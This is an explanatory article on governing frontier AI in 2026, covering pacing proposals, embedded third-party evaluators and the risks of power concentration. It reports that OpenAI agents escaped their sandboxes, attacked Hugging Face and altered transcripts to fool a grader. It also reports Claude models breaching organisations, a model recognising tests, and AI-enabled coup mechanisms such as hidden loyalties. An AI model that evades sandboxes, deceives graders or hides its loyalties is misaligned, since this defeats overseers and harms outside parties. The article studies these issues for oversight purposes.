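# Third-party oversight, federal control and global cooperation for frontier AI, and the risk of concentrated power

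## The proposal and the events that led to it

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A system that led the field two years ago is now ordinary. These systems write software, answer questions and analyse documents, and increasingly they work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little human guidance. Developers train them through a vast computation that tunes a model on text and other data. They may then release the model to customers or keep it for their own work, including work on the next model.

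A company that trains such systems is a frontier developer. There are few of them because training is so expensive. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) estimated that a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and that five to ten US firms build them. The best known are Google, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude). A group of researchers led by Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. They doubted that OpenAI was on a path to develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). By September 2026, the commentator Alberto thought that Anthropic and OpenAI had moved well ahead of all other developers, as he wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

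### Why the companies decide

In the United States, the companies that build frontier models have mostly decided for themselves whether to train them, use them internally or release them. State legislatures have tried to change this, with limited success. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS that covers events up to June 2026, found that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones close to existing industry practice became law.

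Anthropic preferred modest laws for a time. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 the company could see the dangers in general but not the specific form they would take. It feared that an early law would create a lot of paperwork and miss the real risks. So it backed transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. These laws let outsiders see more of what a developer does, but don't give them the power to stop it.

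Rivalry discourages the companies from stopping on their own. Rodriguez (2026) writes in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that every week one developer holds back, a competitor can release something better and take its customers, investors and researchers. Each may therefore want a general slowdown but refuse to go first. OpenAI allowed for this pressure in its safety framework in 2025, when it reserved the right to relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

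Rodriguez's example is GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. When OpenAI found that Astra was extremely good at hacking, it paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests. The testers found that the model could tell it was being tested around half the time, so good behaviour in a test proved little. Rodriguez reports that they told OpenAI they could not say whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. The pause and the release were both OpenAI's to decide.

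### The summer of 2026

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public statement. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. *Pacing the Frontier* said that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet had the tools to deliberately slow the whole field. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not say when they should be used.

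That same month, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures skill at exploiting software flaws. The agents ran in sandboxes, environments meant to seal them off from one another and from the outside world. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece hostile to Amodei's plan, the agents began to communicate through a software repository the sandboxes shared, attacked Hugging Face together, and then altered the transcripts of their activity to trick the automated grader.

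METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Accounts of the attack's purpose differ. The American Conservative says the agents were looking for the benchmark's answers, whereas METR, which studied their reasoning, thought they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI was slow to notice. Its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents had probably done it.

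On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5, had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests that the company had misconfigured. Some of the breaches happened as early as April. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that Mythos 5 had also published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

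These incidents all happened during testing, and no customer had ever used the model behind the Hugging Face attack. A rule that governed only the release of models would have applied too late to prevent that attack.

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that month that he left before his shares in the company had vested and become his to keep. Alberto credits the resignation with bringing safety worries to a mainstream audience. He also mentions the suspicion that it was part of an orchestrated campaign, but considers this irrelevant to whether the worries are sound.

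### The three steps

Amodei (2026) published his proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on Saturday 12 September, within days of Coxon's departure. He argued that developers must slow the growth of their models' capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. He calls this pacing. Companies would continue training models but take the time to align them (make them behave as intended) and safeguard them, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so.

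He gives two reasons. The first is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, which he attributes to AI systems now doing much of the work of building their successors. This is called recursive self-improvement. In its full form it would run without human involvement, but nobody claims the industry has reached that point. The second reason is the Hugging Face attack. He grants that it hurt no one and did little economic damage, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that misbehaved in the same way could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He shows no calculation for that timeframe, so it deserves less weight than the attack, which METR documented from outside.

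In the essay, Amodei also explains why he wants in 2026 what he thought made little sense in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause. He writes that the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or to act coherently in the world, so researchers had nothing useful to do with extra time. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He thinks an extra year or two, well spent, could greatly reduce the risk.

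The plan begins with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished model. Amodei compares this to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. This is the step Anthropic committed to immediately and on its own, while Amodei called on governments to require it of the other frontier developers. Anthropic's commitment was voluntary, so the company could withdraw it.

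Amodei calls the next step democratic coordination. Frontier developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The companies may not be free to do this, because competition law restricts agreements among rivals to hold back what they sell. Amodei therefore wants an antitrust waiver, according to *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* in The New Indian Express. The American Conservative quotes a passage in which he says he would prefer regulation that covers every US frontier developer, since it would also bind those that refuse to cooperate.

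The last step, global coordination, is entirely up to governments. The United States and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian states, to the extent that they can verify compliance. For China, The New Indian Express describes four levels of agreement, starting with a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons and ending with a full pause. Amodei acknowledges that the steps need not happen strictly in order and that some may be much harder than others.

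### Before and after September

The September essay came between two others on the same subject. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* had added a demand that the government be able to block or reverse the release of a model that outside testing shows to be too dangerous. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) later outlined a federal law with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing.

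Across the three essays, Amodei proposed controls at progressively earlier stages. In June he wanted a check at release. By September he wanted outsiders present during training, and by November he wanted a legal limit on how fast AI may build better AI. The summer's incidents explain much of this shift, because a check at release would have missed them.

Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" appeared on 30 November. Amodei reports that by then evaluators had begun work at Anthropic, and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement six technology companies signed in September, had recommended similar steps across the industry. On 1 December, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) called the proposal a step in the right direction that does not go far enough.

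### What the endorsers agreed to

Within 48 hours, the heads of three rival developers had spoken in favour of the September essay. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* collects the wording of their statements, which commit them to very different things, although press accounts tended to present them as a united front.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went furthest. On 12 September he wrote that he agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. The next day he added that OpenAI would welcome a federal framework, but that companies did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin. He accepted the aim and first step of Amodei's proposal but disagreed with Amodei about how much depends on government.

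Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI develops the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right" but named no measure he would take. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, neither his reply nor Altman's fully endorsed the plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed towards the right path but the details needed working through. He then recommended his own company's proposal for an industry-wide standards body that would develop test protocols and work with federal agencies.

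One of the three took on an obligation, the same one Anthropic had already accepted. In these posts, none of them promised to slow training or releases. The governments that the later steps depend on were even less receptive. According to Alberto, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times newspaper treated the plan as an attempt to hold China back.

### Anthropic's commercial interest

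Amodei has a large financial interest in how AI is governed. Anthropic was already preparing to sell shares to the public when he wrote in September. It listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November, eleven days before Part 2 appeared, and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A private sale of shares to other companies took the total past $107 billion, and the offer price valued Anthropic at around $1.5 trillion, WGCU reports. Amodei and his six co-founders together own about 10 per cent, worth nearly $150 billion at that price, according to a Reuters calculation in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). They also sold more than 23 million shares in the offering, worth about $1.9 billion. Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had both spoken up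 for the essay. Their employers, Google and Microsoft, bought shares in the private sale and now profit if Anthropic does.

The plan's effect on this fortune is less obvious than the fortune's size. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. A slowdown that applies to everyone tends to keep the current leaders ahead, and Amodei presents this as an advantage, saying developers could do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI". The American Conservative adds that established companies can afford regulation that would stifle new ones.

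However, Anthropic's valuation depends on growth (revenue in the first half of 2026 rose 1,300 per cent, to $16.3 billion), and slower model development could slow that growth. Amodei had also asked the US Senate for a testing and auditing regime in 2023, the year Claude first went on sale and long before Anthropic had any lead. His interest in the outcome does not refute his argument, but it is a good reason to have someone other than Anthropic check the facts behind it and write the rules.

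### Can it be done, and where would the power go?

The objections that followed the essay come down to two questions. The practical one is whether the plan can be carried out at all. David Sacks, a frequent critic of Amodei, raised it in a crude form when he argued that if the companies think superintelligence (AI far more intelligent than humans) is too dangerous to build, they can agree not to build it, with no new law. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Amodei's November reply that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. The rivalry that Rodriguez describes supports Amodei's view. But if the companies cannot restrain themselves, the plan depends on governments that had shown little wish to slow anything. It also depends on agreements, and someone must be able to check that they are being kept.

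Another question is whether Amodei's proposal would disperse power over frontier AI or only move it to a government, a group of established companies or a world authority. Each step he proposes takes some freedom of action away from frontier developers and gives someone else a say. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the leading developers a cartel that wants competition rules bent in its favour, The Indian Express reports. Nadella, who supported independent auditors, said around the same time that a handful of entities must not control the result. Amodei had acknowledged the risk of concentrated power in June, when he wrote that he worried AI would soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies.

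## What counts as a dangerous concentration of power

Power is concentrated when one person or a small group can impose decisions on everyone else without effective checks. A check is anything that lets other people refuse, block or reverse a decision, such as a court, an election, a rival or an officer who will not pass on an order. It is effective only if those in power can't get round it. A parliament that the ruler can dissolve at will is a weak check, and so is a company board whose members the chief executive can dismiss.

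The definition leaves out motives. A group that could impose its will on a country but has so far behaved well still holds concentrated power, and everyone else depends on its continued good behavior. The group need not have broken any law either, because rulers can often remove checks on their power legally.

### Market share, influence and loss of control

Market share alone is not power in this sense, because a company can sell most of the world's AI and still have to obey judges, pay taxes and keep its customers. But enough market share may become power. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes how in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026. He thinks one to three companies could end up doing nearly all the work that people now do for pay. Those companies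 would each have a larger share of the economy than any company has ever had, and money already buys political power in democracies.

Influence differs from power because the other person can still refuse. The difference shrinks when people can't tell that anyone is influencing them. Kokotajlo expects most American voters to be chatting with AI systems by the 2028 election, and many to get their news through them. He cites an experiment in which researchers had Claude advise someone choosing between a job they cared about and a better-paid one. Claude favoured the better-paid job more often when it was at Anthropic than when it was at OpenAI, and was more likely to find papers that supported the choice. Kokotajlo admits the difference wasn't huge, and the result doesn't show that anyone at Anthropic intended it. He worries that a company could add such a slant on purpose, spread it over millions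 of conversations and plausibly deny it. Slanting career advice is far from swinging an election, but voters can't correct for a slant they don't know about.

Loss of human control over AI is a different danger from concentrated power, because no person would hold the power. Sam Altman separated the two in posts on X on 14 September 2026, quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Shares 2 Ways AI Progress Could Go Very Badly*. He wrote that people could lose control of the future to AI, which he called unacceptable, or that they could keep control of AI but with too few of them having it.

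Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, is concerned with AI takeover. In lectures published in November 2026 as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he put the chance of a takeover at roughly even if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Developers would lose their power in a takeover along with everyone else. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that concentration of power is a separate concern from the extinction risks he spends most of his time on. He also questioned whether it makes sense to talk of anyone controlling a superintelligence.

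If Bourgon's doubt is right, nobody could use a superintelligence to rule, and the second danger would mostly be a case of the first. If he is wrong, progress on the first danger makes the second worse, since a would-be dictator needs an AI that reliably does what its operator wants. Kokotajlo accepts this. In an interview that Burg and Jekielek reported for The Epoch Times, he said that companies that kept control of their superintelligences would still represent "the most insane concentration of power in a tiny group of people". Both dangers could also occur together, because someone who used AI to seize power would have to give it weapons and authority, and would probably get rid of the people best placed to notice it misbehaving.

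### Neither one company nor one country

Altman's second danger is that one person or company could use a very powerful AI to force its worldview on everyone else, which he wrote could have "extremely dystopian" results. According to the Argentine news site Infobae, he added that one country or a single lab could also gain too much power. OpenAI is one of the few labs this could describe. Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that he called the way between the two dangers a "narrow middle path".

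The measures Altman described in the same posts mostly address loss of control. Before training runs that it expects to raise a model's capabilities significantly, OpenAI now writes safety cases, which are structured arguments that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Altman also supported monitoring and independent auditors. An auditor might catch a company misusing its own model, but would not prevent one company or country from getting far ahead of the rest. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that on 30 November he asked for limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. Such limits could protect people from AI, but they would do less to protect most people from whoever sets the limits.

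Amodei had discussed similar questions a day before Altman's September posts, in the CBS News interview *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He said it had always been "very strange" that a private company was building this technology, and that he agreed with people who asked why a government wasn't. When asked whether he would give it up to the government, he replied, "To the right combination of governments", because he thought a single government could abuse the technology just as easily as a single company. He then backed away from a handover and spoke of oversight or "some kind of joint governance" by democratically elected governments.

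Infobae's *Durante demasiado tiempo la industria le mintió a la gente* (2026) reports that an interviewer told Dario Amodei that people feel a few companies do whatever they want. He answered that he knew, that he had never wanted this, and that a way must be found to make it stop being true. That same weekend he told CNN that the technology "belongs to all of us", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*.

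The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both said publicly that no single company or country should hold this power alone, but they are much vaguer about who should hold it. These statements don't bind either company.

Kokotajlo told The Epoch Times that whoever controls an army of superintelligences "would be able to control the country, one way or another". He argues that a superintelligence would be extremely good at everything, including domestic politics. Nuclear weapons are of little use there, since a president can't become dictator by threatening to bomb American cities that vote the wrong way. He also thinks nationalising the companies would not solve the problem, because it would move the power to the presidency, "and then you have to worry about that too".

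His argument assumes that someone builds superintelligence, that it obeys its owner, and that companies and governments put it in charge of things that matter. He grants that current systems are very far from being able to win a civil war or carry out a coup, but thinks they could within a couple of years on the current path. That forecast could easily be wrong. If these capabilities take longer to arrive, his argument about who would hold the power still applies, but there is more time to act.

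### How AI could remove the old checks

Every ruler has depended on other people to carry out orders. An order to arrest the opposition, for example, passes through ministers, officers, clerks and police, any of whom can refuse, stall or leak it. When Soviet hardliners tried to depose Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, special forces officers declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Open refusals like this are rare, but rulers who fear them are more careful about what they order.

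Workers can also check a government, though more slowly, by striking or emigrating, and a state that depends on their taxes has a reason to keep them reasonably content. 80,000 Hours' *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* links this to the rise of democracy, on the grounds that industrial nations needed educated and empowered citizens to use new technology and stay competitive. The link is loose, since the Soviet Union industrialised under a dictatorship, though its leaders still needed people to run the factories.

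AI could weaken these checks one after another. It could first take over office work in government, leaving fewer officials who see what is going on and can object. If AI and robots then produced most of a country's wealth, a strike would do the government little harm. Kokotajlo says governments would have much less reason to care about citizens who had become "mouths to feed". Soldiers would be the last check to go. In a February 2026 interview with CBS News (*Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*), Amodei raised the prospect of a large army of drones or robots with no human soldiers to decide whom to shoot at. A ruler with such an army could stay in power even if everyone else in the country refused to cooperate.

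No state has got this far, and the changes needn't come in that order. They reinforce one another, according to the researcher Rose Hadshar, whose views Qureshi summarises. People are less able to resist once they have lost their economic influence, and may not notice there is anything to resist if their sources of information have broken down.

Hadshar takes seriously the objection that almost everyone would lose from extreme concentration, including some of today's elites and the staff of AI companies that aren't in the lead, so one would expect them to join forces to prevent it. But they would need to recognise the danger and organise while they still had some leverage. Courts and legislatures take months or years to act, and AI progress may not leave them that long.

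### Three mechanisms for seizing power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how someone might use advanced AI to seize power. It argues that a very small group, or even one person, could do so in an established democracy, and it identifies three ways AI makes a coup easier.

1. **Loyalty to one leader.** A head of state or a general replaces human staff with AI systems that obey that person alone. A coup normally needs many supporters, and recruiting them is slow and risky because any of them might talk. AI systems built to follow one person's orders make this unnecessary.
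2. **Hidden loyalties.** People who build an AI system secretly train it to serve them. The authors' example is a military robot that passes its security tests and later carries out a coup for its makers. A hidden loyalty could also spread if developers use one generation of AI to build the next.
3. **Exclusive access.** A few people in an AI company or a government have sole use of AI that surpasses humans at planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons design. They use it to gain power step by step until nobody can stop them.

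The mechanism someone could use depends on their position. For a president who already commands an army, the most useful mechanism would be loyal AI, while an engineer may be able to tamper with a model. In his interview with Wiblin (2025), Davidson describes three kinds of takeover. Plotters could subvert existing armed forces, a private group could build its own AI-controlled forces, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances from within. The last might never look like a coup, because each step could be legal or nearly legal.

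Nobody has carried out an AI-enabled coup, so the case for worrying about one rests on reasoning about how it could happen. The Hugging Face attack weakens part of that case, because plotters would be reckless to stake their lives on AI soldiers as unruly as OpenAI's agents. That obstacle would shrink as developers got better at making AI obey. The attack doesn't reduce the concern about hidden loyalties, which require only that someone hide one disposition from testers, not that anyone can control AI well in general. GPT-6 Astra often recognised tests, and a model with that ability and a hidden loyalty could behave well whenever it was being tested.

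### Why it might not end

People have eventually overthrown or outlived every past dictatorship. In *What Is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2006) describes a world order in which this might no longer be possible. A singleton has a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom does not consider a singleton bad in itself, since it could end wars and arms races, but nobody outside it could correct its mistakes.

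The economist Bryan Caplan (2008) asked in *The Totalitarian Threat* what could make a totalitarian regime last. The Nazi regime fell to foreign armies. The Soviet Union and China became less totalitarian after Stalin and Mao died, because their successors were less committed to the system. Caplan also thinks freer and richer countries abroad undermined belief in these regimes. He concluded that a world government would be especially dangerous, because a totalitarian one would have no rivals to conquer it or undermine belief in it. New technology could also help a regime watch its subjects, keep its leaders alive longer and select loyal successors. He guessed there was a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand.

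This is a guess from a handful of regimes, and North Korea fits it badly, since power there has passed from father to son twice without the country becoming much freer. AI could make such cases more common. An AI system could go on following a founder's instructions after the founder's death, and an AI police force would not lose faith or grow tired of the job. A takeover that people could never reverse would be far worse than one they could reverse in five years, though that would also be terrible.

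### Four possible holders

A company could gain this kind of power by being the first to build AI that greatly outperforms everyone else's. In practice, the chief executive or a few people with access to the model might hold it. The company would start without an army or legal authority over citizens, so it would have to acquire armed force, corrupt someone else's or make armed force irrelevant.

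A government already has police, soldiers and the right to make laws. Sole access to the strongest AI would add to these powers, whether the government built the model or took it from a company. Kokotajlo sees the beginnings of a struggle over control between AI companies and the US government. Power can also be concentrated in one country relative to others. In *Tom Davidson*, Davidson told the European Center for Populism Studies that the United States might eventually have almost sole control over the most powerful systems. Other countries would then need its permission to use them, even if it remained democratic at home.

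A group of incumbents is a handful of established companies that act together. Established companies check one another while they compete, because customers and staff can move to a rival and each company has a reason to expose the others. An agreement among them could remove that check even if no single company became stronger. Cohere's chief executive had this in mind when he called the leading developers a cartel.

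A world authority ruling over all of them might prevent one company or country from dominating the rest, which is the appeal of Amodei's joint governance. But an authority strong enough to do so might itself be a singleton, depending on what it could do without its members' consent. If each of four member governments could veto its decisions, it would be very different from a single office that commands them all.

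### The four questions

Comparing these holders requires asking the same questions about each. The four questions below are this reference's own test, and none of the authors above proposed them as a set.

- Who can act alone?
- Who can see it?
- Who can stop it?
- Can anyone undo the arrangement?

The first question is how few people have to agree before the AI does something that affects everyone else. The second is whether people outside that circle would find out in time, which matters most for hidden loyalties. The third is who has both the authority and the practical means to intervene, since the state transparency laws show that finding out is not enough. The last is whether people could take the power away after it turned out to be a mistake.

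A good answer to one question can't make up for a terrible answer to another. For example, an authority that can stop a project is useless if it never learns of the project. The test doesn't produce a score or measure whether the holder of power is kind or competent. Two hard cases show why it leaves out kindness and competence.

| | A well-meaning company with sole access to the strongest model | An elected government with sole access to the strongest model |
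|---|---|---|
| Who can act alone? | The chief executive, or a few staff who can run the model | The head of government, if the law allows that office to direct the model without anyone's consent |
| Who can see it? | Employees, and any outsiders the company lets in | Officials with clearance, plus legislators, judges and reporters as far as secrecy rules permit |
| Who can stop it? | The board, staff who refuse, or a state with suitable laws and enough force | Courts, the legislature, or officials and soldiers who refuse |
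| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, while the state remains stronger or rivals can catch up | Yes, at an election, if the vote is fair and the losers hand over the model |

If someone is going to have the strongest model first, it is reasonable to prefer a careful company, which might use the lead to slow down and do safety work. But this only works while the company stays careful. A new chief executive, a theft of the model or pressure from competitors could change that quickly, and OpenAI's safety framework explicitly allowed for competitive pressure to do so. Employees can object, but Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew publicity without stopping anything. Infobae quotes his complaint that decisions about superintelligence should not come out of a private company's Slack, its internal chat system, which applies equally to good and bad companies.

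The government looks better on paper than a company does. Voters chose it, judges can overrule it, and it may have to leave office on a set date. However, it is also closer to a dangerous concentration of power, since it already has the soldiers and police that a company would have to build or subvert. Foreigners have no vote in it. Most of the checks on it also depend on people, such as clerks who count ballots honestly, officials who leak, and officers who disobey illegal orders. A government that gained sole access to the model and kept those people in their jobs would still face real checks. If it used the model to replace them, the answers to all four questions could get much worse even without any change to the constitution.

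## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

An AI company's staff know far more about its models than outsiders do. They can read the training records, watch what agents do on internal systems and hear colleagues' concerns. Outsiders mostly see the finished product and whatever the company decides to publish. Amodei's first step would place outside evaluators inside the company, alongside its staff. By December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both agreed to let evaluators in, though on very different terms.

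### Testing, auditing and embedding

Evaluators have tested models before release for several years. They give a model questions or tasks to find out how capable it is (at hacking, for instance) or whether it misbehaves. The developer can then fix problems and run more tests before deciding whether to release the model. OpenAI has given outside groups access to early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. Their tests of GPT-5 covered deception, hacking and planning laboratory experiments, among other things.

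A model may behave differently outside a test. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, says it is very hard to make test results informative about other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that the problem grows as evaluators move from a single model to many agents, because more things can alter the result. Many agents carried out the Hugging Face attack together, and testing one agent alone might have shown nothing unusual. METR wrote about its early testing in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, explaining that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or that it provided meaningful oversight.

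An audit of a company's claims starts from a document the company has written, usually a report arguing that its models pose little risk. METR audited part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. For each major claim, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* considers whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR agrees with it overall. An audit can catch bad arguments that a test would miss, but the company still picks the claims and most of the evidence, so an auditor could approve every argument in a report that leaves out the worst problem. thezvi supports independent audits, but doesn't know how a law could specify a risk report that an unwilling company would find hard to game.

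Embedded evaluators can look for things the company did not think to mention, or preferred not to. They may be able to follow a training run as it happens and ask the people running it what went wrong. This could show whether a troubling incident was isolated or part of a wider problem, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out.

| | Testing a finished model | Auditing a company's claims | Embedded evaluation |
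|---|---|---|---|
| What the outsider sees | The model, sometimes in an early version, and its responses | The company's report and some of the evidence behind it | Internal tools, documents, training records and staff, as far as the agreement allows |
| What the outsider may publish | Often a summary that the company has reviewed first | An opinion on the report, without confidential material | Anything from nothing without approval to everything outside a few set categories |
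| What the outsider may stop | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to its internal systems. Reuters reports that they have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

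METR's team can't see customer data, legally privileged information (such as advice from Anthropic's lawyers) or the models' architecture, meaning the design of their networks. Architecture is a valuable trade secret, but it can also matter for safety. Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning that a model writes out, which would be harder if the model's design let it do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has such a design, but METR would have trouble confirming that it doesn't.

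METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without asking permission. Anthropic can't veto a finding, but it can require METR to remove material in a few narrow categories. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* gives customer data, privileged information and "certain model architecture details" as examples. METR may object publicly to a removal, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. For example, if Anthropic cut a passage about a design feature that made a model's behaviour hard to monitor, METR could tell readers that something was missing, what kind of information it was, and that it considered the cut unjustified. Readers wouldn't know what the feature was, but they would have reason to trust the rest of the report a little less.

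METR has the best terms of any evaluator at Anthropic, which is setting up three tiers of access.

1. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and had already published a pilot review of the previous report.
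2. Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, which they may dispute publicly.
3. The third tier adds employee-like access, with publication rights similar to the second. Only METR has reached it.

Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the current review. It told Reuters that it keeps the right to approve new evaluators' reports while they learn how its models work and the two sides build a relationship. This is a sensible way to avoid mistakes by newcomers, but it also means an evaluator must keep Anthropic's goodwill during that period before it can criticise the company freely.

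Six people is a small team for a company of Anthropic's size. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they will have as many documents to read as employees do and will spend most of their time keeping up. John Strand, who owns the security firm Black Hills Information Security, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week. Both can be right, since six good researchers can investigate a handful of questions properly, which is much better than investigating none. But if they report no serious problems, the public learns only about the areas they had time to reach.

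Hiring more evaluators may be harder than making room for them inside AI companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, found in its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that few organisations could do rigorous and secure assessments, and that a lack of technical standards led to inconsistent study designs. METR, at least, is attracting funding, with commitments of around $71 million raised in the six months to August, according to its *Updates*. But METR is also one of OpenAI's evaluators, so much of what the public learns about the two leading developers depends on one small organisation.

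### OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Each has its own topic, and thezvi quotes the published terms at length.

Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. Apollo will check OpenAI's claims that training did not reward such subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. In the first stage, Apollo can examine training data, monitoring records and checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training), and talk to researchers who can explain them. It will publish two reports that also list the questions it could not assess.

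METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score on a task, which can teach a model to cheat. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed, and it can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than the broad survey METR proposed. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. A second study, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on the two agreeing on its scope.

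Transluce has six weeks to judge whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough and broad enough. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious gap because the model behind the Hugging Face attack was unreleased. The two organisations plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how test results affect release decisions.

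Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. It will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, but it will also publish some of them. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. That refusal is a sign of independence, though it is still awkward for an evaluator to have a client that might want to buy it.

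Under its terms, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

An engineer might tell Apollo that managers ignored a warning before a training run. OpenAI could fairly object to publishing this immediately, because the engineer might be wrong or know only some of the facts. But if nobody wrote the warning down, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm an accusation against itself. The request also shows OpenAI that somebody talked, and in a small team OpenAI might easily guess who.

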